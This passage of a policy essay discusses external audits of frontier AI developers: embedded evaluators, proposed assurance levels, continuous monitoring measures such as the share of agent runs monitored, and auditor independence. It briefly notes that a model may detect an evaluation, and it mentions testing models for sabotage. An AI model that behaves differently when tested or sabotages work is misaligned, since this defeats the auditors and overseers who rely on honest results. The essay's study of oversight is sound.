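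The White House Accord calls for an external auditor as well as a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies can't be sued for breaking the Accord itself, but a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor when it didn't might still face a deception case, the kind that led to Facebook's first order.

### Embedded evaluators and levels of access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting them. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator working inside a company could see an alert while staff are still deciding how to respond, whereas an annual auditor would read about it months later.

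The pledges had not visibly changed external testing by the end of November. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra under its existing voluntary agreement. The pledges will mean more once the companies publish the terms, especially who can end an evaluator's placement and whether the evaluator may warn a regulator without the company's permission. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI showed that outsiders with good access can still face limits on what they may investigate.

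Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would indicate how much an audit relied on the company. They place the best current practice at level 1. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at levels 3 and 4.

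Publishing an audit's level would help directors notice when two "independent audits" differ greatly in depth. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they have a stake in it, and the design is largely untested. Its central idea, that auditors should disclose what they took on trust, doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal.

### Annual audits and continuous measures

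OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If a developer kept releasing models at that pace, the next annual audit would come, on average, about six months after a model's release, and the developer would have replaced the model twice by then.

An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can veto a release and whether safety staff answer to the product team. Brundage and colleagues would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, so that a result for one model expires when the developer alters the model instead of staying on a website until the next audit.

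Continuous operating measures could include the share of agent runs with working monitoring, the age of the oldest unresolved alert, and the number of safety waivers in force. At OpenAI, 14 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who visited on one random day of the year would have had about a 4% chance of arriving during those 14 days. A weekly list of unresolved alerts would have given the board's committee one or two chances to ask about the alert, but only if staff had not closed it.

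The developer produces these measures, so an auditor has to check them. Suppose the developer reports that it monitors 99% of agent runs, but the true figure is 90%. If the auditor picks 50 runs at random, there is a 97% chance that at least two will lack monitoring, compared with 9% if the claim were true. A small sample can therefore expose a large exaggeration, but only if the auditor draws it from a complete list of runs.

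### Arguments for and against audits

An outside auditor has no launch date to meet and can catch mistakes that the developer's team has stopped noticing. An auditor who works for several developers may also recognise a fault they share, as Irregular did when four companies had the same problem in its tests. Brundage and colleagues add that customers and insurers could use one credible audit instead of each investigating the developer themselves. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that their competitors avoid, which is an argument for requiring audits by law.

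A shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle to external audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) listed 438 people and 189 organisations with work relevant to algorithmic audits, but few are likely to know how to test a frontier model for sabotage. New York's market was concentrated, with three firms producing 56% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold helps, because only a few developers will need audits at first. Several organisations could also combine their expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by speciality.

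Auditors who depend on a client for their next contract have a reason to please it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 500 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

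An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating an evaluation is harder than repeating a pollution reading, since a model may detect the test, but a second team could at least rerun the auditor's calculations. None of the four schemes in the table takes the choice of auditor away from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

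A board that receives a clean audit may also stop paying for other independent checks and end up knowing less than before. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. An audit report should state what the auditor did not test as prominently as its conclusion. As at Texas City, even a correct finding may change nothing, so somebody must also have the power to insist on repairs.

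Companies worry that auditors will leak model weights, attack methods or trade secrets. The risk is real, and it grows with the number of auditors. But developers already let outside security testers into their systems, and an auditor can read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This protects the secret but weakens the evidence, because the auditor must trust a summary from a system the developer may have built.
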